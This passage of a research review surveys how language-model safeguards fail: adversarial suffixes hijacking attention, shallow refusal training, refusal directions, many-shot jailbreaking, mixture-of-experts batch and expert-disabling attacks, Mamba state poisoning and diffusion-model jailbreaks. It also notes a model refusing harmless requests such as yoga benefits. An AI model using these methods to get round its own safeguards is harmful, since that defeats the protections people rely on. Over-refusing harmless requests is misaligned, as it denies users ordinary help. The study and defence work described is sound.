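The figures for PaLM 2 are probably somewhat high, because Zou and colleagues checked eight answers to each request and counted the attack as a success if any one of them complied. They suspect that the suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. The very low success rate for Claude 2 shows that, even in 2023, the suffixes did not reliably transfer to other models.

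### The last tokens before the answer

When a suffix succeeds, the model still receives the full harmful request. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) investigated what the suffix changes inside the model. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open chat model, using one harmful request to search for each suffix, and then tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 percent of these requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent.

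A few template tokens between the prompt and the answer mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. To find out which path from the suffix to the answer matters, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and masked one attention path at a time in every layer. Masking the path from the suffix to the template tokens made nearly all the attacks fail, while masking the paths from the suffix to later positions stopped them only occasionally.

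Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether the suffix only makes the model open with an agreeing phrase, in which case the block might work just by preventing that opening. They wrote the phrase into the answer themselves and repeated the test. For most suffixes, the block still made over 60 percent of the attacks fail, so the suffix must do more than supply the first words.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. For 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed.

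Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last template token. An attention layer's output there is a sum, $Y=\sum_i Y_i$, where $Y_i$ is the contribution of token $i$: its value vector, multiplied by its attention weight and a learned matrix, and added up over all heads. The dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T=\frac{\left\langle \sum_{i\in T}Y_i,\;Y\right\rangle}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

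Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), for a total of (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0)/16 = 0.75, and the request's is 0.25. The scores of all tokens sum to one, but they differ from attention weights because they also depend on the length and direction of each token's value vector. A token with a long value vector can dominate even with a modest attention weight, and only the component of its contribution along the direction of the total affects its score.

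The suffixes were about 1.5 times as dominant as other text in the same place, including random strings, irrelevant facts, style instructions, and hand-written jailbreaks. This figure is an average over the upper half of the layers. In some layers, the suffix accounted for almost all of the attention output and the request contributed almost nothing.

More dominant suffixes also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, there was a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 in the layers where the link was strongest. The trend persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at prompts the model had refused, so dominance is not merely a by-product of a successful attack.

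The suffix and the request compete for attention in one softmax, as the photograph and the instruction do in Flux Kontext. These particular strings receive so much more attention than ordinary text of similar length because of the learned matrices, which the search exploits, and not because of the softmax itself.

The finding suggests a defence that needs no retraining. While the model runs, a program takes the contributions from the user's tokens to the template tokens, picks the 1 percent with the largest attention weights, and shrinks those to a tenth of their size. On a test set of attacks chosen to be hard, the success rate fell from 60.0 to 9.3 percent for Gemma 2, to 16.3 percent for Qwen 2.5 and to 23.7 percent for Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most 2.2 points.

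These suffixes came from searches against the undefended models. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for a suffix that spreads its influence over many smaller contributions, but Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test such an attack. Most of their analysis also uses one small model and one search method.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that a few positions just before the answer matter so much because safety training mostly changes how the answer begins. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of its answers to 330 harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with the same kind of opening, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent, even though that model had no safety training. The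 base model had already learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training only has to make that opening likely.

To test whether it does much else, they compared the safety-trained model $\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}$ with its base model $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ one token at a time. They fed both models a harmful request $x$ with a harmful answer $y$ and calculated the divergence between the predictions for position $k$:

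$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big).$$

The divergence is zero when the predictions agree. If there are only two possible tokens, and one model assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other assigns 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. For probabilities of 0.50 and 0.50 against 0.45 and 0.55, it is only 0.005. In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model did.

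The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the product of the probability of its first token and the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

If training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8, the model gives this answer 0.08 percent of the time and looks safe in tests. But if something else supplies the first token, the model gives the answer 80 percent of the time. Ordinary training does little to lower the second factor. Example answers written by people rarely begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

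To teach Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 256 harmful requests. In half the cases, the training answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before the refusal. To keep the model useful, they also included harmless requests paired with its own earlier answers. The table shows attack success rates before and after fine-tuning.

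| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Suffix, first set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Suffix, second set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

On a test of usefulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The architecture can support a deeper kind of refusal, and a few hundred examples were enough to produce much of it with little loss of usefulness. This is strong evidence that the shallowness comes from training.

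Suffixes kept more of their effect than harmful openings did, especially on the second set of requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues' result with the supplied opening helps explain this. A suffix that also suppresses the request inside the model can still work after the model has learned to recover from a harmful opening.

Shallowness also makes safety training easy to undo. After six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, the share of Llama 2's answers that were harmful rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and the predictions for the first tokens changed most. A variant of fine-tuning that keeps predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's held the rate to 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for standard fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could use this protection, but people who download the weights can leave it out.

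More recent work also treats depth as something training can change. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that ordering training examples in stages raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models.

A model may recognise that its answer is harmful even when it is well into writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted the tokens normally used to open the model's turn into the middle of an answer. The internal vectors at these tokens separated harmful from harmless text far better than those at the answer's own tokens, and the separation became clearer as the answer grew longer. The information is available mid-answer, but the model seems to combine it mainly at these template tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes dominate the same kind of token.

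### Refusal as a direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They calculated this direction as the difference between a model's average internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests. Removing it made the models answer most harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

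Arditi and colleagues also tested how suffixes affect the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. Harmful requests activated it strongly, with or without a random suffix, but an adversarial suffix reduced the activation to about the level of harmless requests. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This was an early sign of what Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured, but it came from one small model and one suffix.

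There is more than one such direction, contrary to the earlier claim. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions with gradients instead of comparing averages. They found several that control refusal independently, and cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone with two basis directions $b_1$ and $b_2$ contains every mixture $\lambda_1b_1+\lambda_2b_2$ with non-negative weights. They also showed that two directions at right angles need not be independent, because removing one can change the other in a later layer.

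Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) explain why the simpler account worked so well in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They collected 11 groups of requests that models should or do decline, for reasons such as danger, missing information or a lack of ability. The directions for these groups differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma 2 9B. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model phrased its refusal. Removing the safety direction stopped refusals on grounds of danger, but the model still declined about 30 to 50 percent of requests in the groups unrelated to safety.

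Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and another for refusal at the template tokens after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the model still represents the request as harmful.

Researchers continue to extract refusal directions from newer models, including Qwen3-8B in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). Manipulating a direction requires the model's weights, but the findings are also relevant to suffixes because they show that refusal depends on a few quantities at a few positions. A suffix only has to lower those quantities, rather than change everything the model has computed about a request.

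### A theorem about remaining probability

Better training might spread this control more widely, but one theoretical result suggests a limit to what training can achieve. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a prompt exists for any behaviour that training has made rare but has not removed. They treat a model's distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

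$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+ .$$

Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. After a prompt $s$, however, the weight of the bad part is no longer $\alpha$ but

$$\frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)} .$$

A prompt that is much more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ therefore shifts the model towards $P_-$. Suppose $\alpha$ is one in 100 million and each sentence of the prompt is $e^5$ (about 148) times more probable under the bad part. After four sentences, the odds are $10^{-8}\times e^{20}$, or almost 5 to 1 in favour of the bad part.

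To state the theorem, Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Two assumptions are essential. The average score of the bad part must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after every prompt. And for text drawn from the bad part, the two parts must remain distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence favours $P_-$ by more than $\beta$ on average, measured as a difference in log probability. Then a prompt of

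$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\right)$$

sentences exists that brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma+\epsilon$.

Because of the logarithm, making the bad part of the model rarer through training does little to lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. With $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the attacker needs about 4.4 sentences when $\alpha$ is $10^{-8}$, and only 6.7 when it is 100,000 times smaller, at $10^{-13}$. Choosing the best of $n$ answers adds only $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences. A protective prompt from the developer helps more, because the attacker's prompt then has to grow in proportion to the length of the developer's.

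Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B Chat. They could not access the bad part of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used its text as the prompt. A few sentences, roughly as many as they had estimated, made the original model disagreeable too. $\beta$ was about five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the base model. If that holds generally, safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. They leave this as a conjecture, and their experiment used stand-ins for the real parts of the model.

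How far the theorem applies depends on whether real models meet its assumptions. A model need not have a part that stays bad, even though any distribution can be split into two parts and the softmax gives every possible text a positive probability. Suppose that, after each bad sentence, a model has only a 10 percent chance of producing another. The probability of $n$ bad sentences in a row is then $0.1^n$, which keeps shrinking as the text gets longer, so no fixed $\alpha$ describes a persistently bad part. The training by Qi and colleagues, which teaches a model to return to refusing, makes long runs of bad sentences less likely in this way.

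The distinguishability assumption can also fail. If good and bad text become harder to tell apart as a conversation continues, each new sentence shifts the odds less, and the required prompt may be much longer. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, so the model might recover afterwards. The proof also builds its prompt by sampling from $P_-$, which an attacker normally cannot do.

The proof uses only the fact that a model adapts its predictions to the text so far. It does not depend on attention or any other part of a transformer, so it applies to every language model that meets the assumptions. Adversarial suffixes do not look like samples from a badly behaved writer, so the theorem does not explain them directly. The prompt length in the theorem is an upper limit, and shorter prompts of a different kind may exist.

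### Many examples in a long context

Developers cannot remove this adaptation without losing something valuable, because models also use it to learn a new task from examples in the prompt. In 2024, Anil and colleagues reported in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a study led by Anthropic, that the same ability can work against safety training. They filled long prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and found that the models became steadily more likely to comply with a new one. The trend followed a power law. If $p$ is the probability of the harmful answer and $n$ the number of examples, then roughly

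$$-\log p\approx C\,n^{-a}.$$

With illustrative values of $C=8$ and $a=0.5$, the probability is 0.03 percent with one example, 14 percent with 16 and 61 percent with 256. Learning harmless tasks from examples followed similar curves. Further safety training mainly increased $C$ and left the exponent $a$ almost unchanged. With $a=0.5$, doubling $C$ means that an attacker needs four times as many examples for the same result. This is a useful obstacle when prompts are short, but a weaker one when a model accepts very long prompts.

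A power law differs from the curve in Wolf and colleagues' theory, where the change is slow at first and then sudden. In both, however, the preceding text gradually shifts the model's behavior, and additional training helps less than one might hope.

### Why some suffixes transfer

A suffix found on one model can be used to attack a closed model only if both models respond to it similarly. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for measurable properties that predict this. For each of four open models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

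The best predictor of success was how far a suffix pushed the model's internal vector away from the refusal direction. When this factor was considered alone, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 4 in Llama 3.2 1B, 13 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 35 in Llama 2 7B. Changes at right angles to the refusal direction mattered less, and their effect was inconsistent. In Vicuna, requests that strongly activated the refusal direction from the start were much harder to attack. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5 percent of the variation in every model.

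Part of this result is nearly true by definition, because a suffix that stops a model from refusing will nearly always reduce the activity that controls refusal. It describes what a successful transfer looks like inside the model more than it explains why transfer occurs. The weak effect of meaning is more informative because it suggests that suffixes act on a general refusal mechanism and depend little on the subject of the request, which fits the dominance results.

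The evidence on transfer between models is more limited, because Ball and colleagues tested it only between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes found on Llama, the harder model to attack, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. The push away from refusal again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but too few attacks transferred from Qwen to Llama to draw a conclusion. It is still unclear why separately trained models respond to the same suffixes. Shared training data is a plausible reason, as it was for image classifiers, and training on another model's answers, as was done with Vicuna, should strengthen the effect. Every language model also learns to interpret text, whereas jailbreak images seem to depend on a connector that differs from model to model.

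None of these studies measured suffix transfer to the leading models of 2026, so the rates from 2023 should not be assumed to apply to them. The two models in the transfer test are small and date from 2024. Developers' own results, such as OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, are encouraging, but their tests mix many kinds of attack, and a model that resists readable tricks may not resist strings found by gradient search. Commercial services can also filter out text that looks like gibberish before it reaches the model, so a failed attack on a service is weak evidence about the model itself.

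### How much retraining can fix

Most of the variation in attack success comes from training. The same suffix search had very different success rates on Vicuna and Llama 2, which have nearly identical designs, and Qi and colleagues changed one model's behaviour substantially with a few hundred training examples. Ordinary safety training concentrates refusal in an answer's first tokens, and developers can correct much of this through training.

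The architecture contributes in a narrower way, by letting everything in the user's message compete for attention at the positions that determine how the answer begins, with no share reserved for the request itself. Safety training can make a harmful shift of attention harder to find, but it adjusts the same weights that the attacker uses to search, and it covers only the strings included in training. The best results so far are similar in size for training and for changes to the attention computation. Deeper training cut the success rate of suffix attacks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in Llama 2, and shrinking the largest attention contributions cut it by a factor of 2.5 to 6 in three other models. The tests differ too much to rank the two remedies, and nobody has published a test of both together against an attacker who knows about them.

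Replacing attention would probably not be enough either. Wallace and colleagues' triggers worked on networks with quite different designs, and preceding text influences any model that adapts to its context, which is the effect Wolf and colleagues analysed.

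## Mixture-of-experts, state-space and text diffusion models (since 2024)

Three newer designs allow a rough test of which weaknesses come from standard attention or from generating text left to right. Mixture-of-experts models keep attention but divide the feed-forward networks, state-space models replace some or all of the attention, and text diffusion models drop the left-to-right order. In most published comparisons, the models also differ in size or training data, so the results are weaker evidence about the design than they seem.

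### Experts that share a batch

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with several alternatives, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the $k$ experts with the highest scores. If the router gives expert $e$ the weight $p_e$, the output for a token's vector $x$ is

$$y=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top }k}p_e\,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x).$$

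Mixtral-8x7B routes each token to two of the eight experts in each layer, so it uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token.

Online services usually run several users' prompts together as a batch. In an ordinary transformer these prompts do not affect one another, but Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that experts can create a connection. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert accepts, because uneven loads waste hardware. For $n$ experts and $B$ prompts of $T$ tokens each, the limit is

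$$\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{kCBT}{n}\right),$$

where $C$ sets how much unevenness the system tolerates. A token that reaches a full expert goes without that expert's contribution. An attacker whose tokens fill the expert first can therefore change the answer to someone else's prompt.

Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this on a batch of eight 12-token prompts, one of which asked Mixtral for the sum of 1 and 1. They capped each expert at 38 of the batch's 96 tokens, a $C$ of about 1.6. At first the model gave "2" a probability of 25.9 percent and "1" about 20 percent. A random search then altered the other seven prompts. After 60 rounds, their tokens had filled one expert and displaced the target prompt from it, and "1" had become the most likely answer.

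The attack needs a limit on how many tokens each expert accepts, a router that assigns tokens in batch order, and hostile prompts in the same batch as the victim's. In this test the attacker also controlled every other prompt in the batch and put the victim's last. The search failed when the victim's prompt came first, when $C$ was 2 or more, or when the operator shuffled the batch. Mixtral sets no limit by default, so Hayes and colleagues had to add one. The weakness is largely a deployment fault, because an operator can remove it without retraining the model, but a model without experts could not have it. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a worse consequence for systems in which the experts choose their tokens. An attacker with a local copy of the model could check guesses about another user's prompt in the same batch.

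### How much refusal depends on a few experts

Experts might also concentrate safety behaviour in a small part of the model. *SAFEx* (2025) looked for experts that were highly active when a model received plain harmful requests but not when it received jailbreak versions of them. Disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its refusal rate from 93.6 to 71.6 percent, and disabling two of Mixtral's 256 lowered that model's rate from 70.8 to 51.2 percent. Disabling 15 less carefully selected experts in the Qwen model lowered its rate by only 7 percentage points, so the effect depends on which experts are disabled.

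How often a model uses an expert is a poor guide to that expert's influence. In *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026) ranked each expert by how strongly the model's prediction error on harmful prompts, compared with harmless ones, responded to the router weights that select it. They then disabled the top experts and counted how many of 100 new harmful requests the model refused. For each model, the table shows the setting at which this ranking had its largest effect. The last column shows the results when they disabled the same number of experts in each layer but chose them by frequency of use.

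| Model | Experts disabled | Refusals before | After, chosen by gradient | After, chosen by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5 of 256 | 58 | 49 | 54 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 31 of 1,440 | 94 | 82 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 35 of 1,728 | 82 | 59 | 78 |
| OLMoE | 21 of 1,024 | 34 | 9 | 44 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 of 6,144 | 94 | 74 | 93 |

None of the answers became incoherent, so the models were complying rather than just breaking down. But the effect is modest in most of the models, and OLMoE initially refused only a third of the requests. In Qwen3, 57 experts made about as much difference here as 12 did in *SAFEx*, which suggests that such counts depend on the prompts and the selection method.

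Other work finds refusal more widely spread. *GateBreaker* (2025) examined one middle layer in each of two models and concluded that a dedicated "safety expert" may not exist. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) applied the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues to three models. Subtracting a direction calculated from a whole layer made the models answer 66 to 94 percent of harmful requests. A direction calculated from one expert's output achieved an average of 78 percent of that effect when the search could choose the expert's location, but 54 percent at the location that worked best for the whole layer. At that second location, the expert directions achieved even less when the system prompt included a safety instruction. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention carries the part of refusal that depends on such instructions.

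Routing seems to depend little on whether a model is refusing. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *RARE* that a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request took more similar routes through the experts than refusals of two different requests did. Routing mostly followed the topic. They also found that four steering methods succeeded 9.5 percent of the time on average on Mixtral, but 51.8 percent when the tokens kept their original experts. Free routing may not protect a model against tampering in general, however, because Marbut and colleagues left the router free and still reached 92 percent on Mixtral, up from 46 percent without steering.

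These results don't show that mixture-of-experts models are less safe than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. *SAFEx* offers the nearest comparison, in which jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate by 48.4 percentage points in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 in the dense Qwen3-32B. The two models have similar total sizes, but Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3.3 billion parameters per token, compared with 32 billion for Qwen3-32B. Their safety training may also differ, so the gap could have several causes.

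Disabling experts requires control of the model, but Siddiky and colleagues cite attacks that use prompts alone to steer a model towards poorly aligned experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead uses the division into experts for safety, moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can then remove. In Qwen3.5, this cut the score on a hazardous biology test from 83.2 to 32.4 percent, but also lowered the MMLU score from 82.4 to 77.2. The method is not clearly better than RMU, an existing way to remove knowledge from a model. RMU reached 44.1 percent on the biology test with no loss on MMLU, and on Gemma 4 it gave better results on both tests.

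### A memory of fixed size

A state-space model reads a text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a hidden state, a block of numbers whose size never grows. In Mamba, the best-known design, each layer updates the state $h$ with the current token's vector $x_t$ and computes its output $y_t$ from the result:

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t .$$

$A_t$ determines how much of the old state the model keeps, and $B_t$ determines how much the new token adds. Both depend on the token, so the text controls what the model forgets. The computation needed to process a text grows linearly with its length, whereas the number of attention scores grows quadratically.

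If one number in Mamba's state is 10, and each of the next six tokens cuts it to 30 percent of its value and then adds 1, it ends at about 1.43, of which the original 10 contributes only 0.007. Mamba keeps no separate record of earlier tokens, whereas attention keeps their keys and values available to every later position, even when an inserted token takes weight from them.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, tested whether short inputs can exploit this. They first searched for six-token sequences that would erase earlier text from the first layer's state. After the most effective sequence, the state was almost the same whether or not a text had preceded the sequence, with a cosine similarity of 0.997.

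The main test gave a model the abstract of a scientific paper, then a short disruptive passage, six other abstracts, and true-or-false questions about the first one. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect answers. Mamba-2.8B's score fell from 0.242 without a disruptive passage to an average of 0.091 across seven such passages, while the score of Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, went from 0.033 to 0.053.

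The comparison between Mamba and Pythia is rare in holding both size and training data fixed, but Pythia was barely better than guessing even without a disruptive passage, so its accuracy could hardly fall. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore added SmolLM3-3B, a transformer that answered everything correctly without a disruptive passage and almost everything with one. However, its training differed from Mamba's and included instruction tuning, and they could find no instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size. The argument that Mamba's design causes the forgetting therefore rests partly on the mathematics of its state, which predicts this kind of forgetting.

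Another possible explanation is that Mamba followed instructions to disregard earlier text, which many of the passages contained. A further test makes this less likely. When a passage imitated the end of a finished task, Mamba's accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points if the passage described the material as deleted, and still fell by 5.4 points if it described the material as safely stored.

Hybrid models combine state-space layers with attention, which could recover information the state has lost. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, kept a nearly perfect score with all seven disruptive passages. An optimised sequence reduced it to guessing, but that sequence contained a special end-of-text token and had the same effect on Pythia, so it is poor evidence of a weakness in the state. Nemotron-3-Nano, another hybrid, scored 0.892 without a disruptive passage and between 0.683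 and 1.000 with one.

Le Mercier and colleagues also put such passages in front of ordinary prompt injections. The injections' success score rose from 0.49 to 0.74 for Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.27 to 0.17 for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers attribute Jamba's larger rise to its state-space layers. However, the passage combined several tricks, one of which lowered the larger Llama's score when used alone. Another, the imitation of a finished task, multiplied the score by about 1.46 for both Jamba and the larger Llama when used alone. The models also differ in size and training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of Jamba's state-space memory. It does show that a model with most of its attention replaced is still vulnerable to prompt injection.

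The disturbance is easy to detect in the model's internal activations. Across the passages, the output size of one middle layer in Mamba had a correlation of −0.97 with the loss of accuracy. *CLASP* (2026), a detector built on such signals, found poisoned documents with an F1 score of 99.3 percent in a test limited to CVs.

### Filling in masked text

Text diffusion models usually hide words instead of adding Gaussian noise, which makes little sense for words. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes the method. During training, a random share of a text's tokens is replaced with a mask token, and the model learns to fill them in. To write an answer, the model starts with every position masked, predicts them all at once, keeps a few of the predictions and repeats. Each prediction can use the words on both sides of a gap.

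Safety training aimed at an answer's first words may not carry over to text diffusion models. These models may fill in the middle or end of an answer first, so harmful content may be written before an opening refusal. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) traces a weakness to the combination of writing words in parallel and using context from both sides. The model tends to fill in missing words to fit the surrounding text, even when that text is harmful.

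Safety seems to depend on the order of the steps as well as the order of the words. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) fixed a short phrase of refusal or agreement at various positions in the answer before the first step. At every position, a refusal made the rest of the answer safer and an agreement made it more harmful, with the largest effect at the beginning of the answer. Safety can thus depend mainly on the early steps, as it does on the early words. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), Yamabe and Sakuma found that a single agreeing token inserted partway through the process could steer the whole answer. Inserting it requires control of the generation process, which a customer of a chat service normally lacks.

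Text diffusion models have often looked more robust than left-to-right models against attacks designed for the latter. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Zou and colleagues' suffix search on the diffusion model LLaDA-1.5. It succeeded in 16 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent in another group's test on Llama 3 8B. Several prompt-only attacks also succeeded less often on three diffusion models than on GPT-4o.

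Their explanation is that each step moves the answer back towards safety. If $D_t$ is the probability that the answer is unsafe at step $t$, counting down to 0, they assume that

$$D_{t-1}\le\alpha_t D_t,\qquad 0\le\alpha_t<1 .$$

With 32 steps and $\alpha_t=0.9$ throughout, even an answer certain to be unsafe at first would end up unsafe only 3.4 percent of the time. The inequality is assumed rather than derived from the design. The supporting measurements on LLaDA-1.5 show a falling trend, but any answer containing certain stock phrases counted as safe.

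This seems to conflict with the finding that early words steer everything after them. The likely difference is whether the model can still change those words. Under the suffix attack, agreeing phrases appeared in early steps and refusals later replaced them, so the phrases were probably tentative predictions. In the experiments with fixed phrases, the model could not replace them.

The protection also fails when the harmful request sits inside a larger, harmless-looking task with a fixed structure. When He and colleagues tested this attack, the estimated product of the $\alpha_t$ stayed close to 1. The attack succeeded on 86 percent of the requests in one benchmark with LLaDA, 87 percent with LLaDA-1.5 and 33 percent with Dream. Google's Gemini Diffusion also gave unsafe answers to five of ten requests, but that sample is too small for a reliable rate.

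*Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack designed for diffusion models succeeded far more often than the suffix search. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | Request alone | Suffix search | Attack designed for diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 17.7% | 24.3% | 76.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 16.7% | 28.3% | 76.5% |
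| Dream | 0.0% | 6.7% | 76.5% |
| MMaDA | 29.0% | 38.5% | 61.3% |

Dream refused every plain request and resisted the suffixes best, yet it was as vulnerable as LLaDA to the specialised attack. The low success rates of older attacks therefore partly reflect a poor fit between attack and model. Measured success rates also depend on the program that scores the answers. On JailbreakBench, He and colleagues found that one prompt-rewriting attack succeeded against Dream in 11 percent of cases, while Gan and colleagues, who used a different scoring program, found 74 percent.

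Developers can adapt safety training to text diffusion. *A2D* (2025) trains a model to put an end-of-text token at any masked position inside a harmful answer, however much of the answer is already visible. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the model writes its answer, which lowered the average success rate of six attacks on four models from 47.9 to 14.7 percent. So a good part of the weakness lies in training and in the rule for keeping predictions, which developers can change without giving up diffusion.

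It remains unclear whether diffusion itself makes a model safer. LLaDA-1.5 and Llama 3 8B differ in their training data and safety training, and GPT-4o is a commercial model of undisclosed size. He and colleagues made LLaDA-1.5 write from left to right for the suffix test, so the order of writing cannot explain its lower rate there. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same text and give them the same safety training. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, did the first half on a small scale, training both kinds on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories for the same number of steps. The study measured fluency and variety, not safety. The left-to-right model began 99.8 percent of its stories with the same word, while 93.4 percent of the diffusion model's five-word openings were unique.
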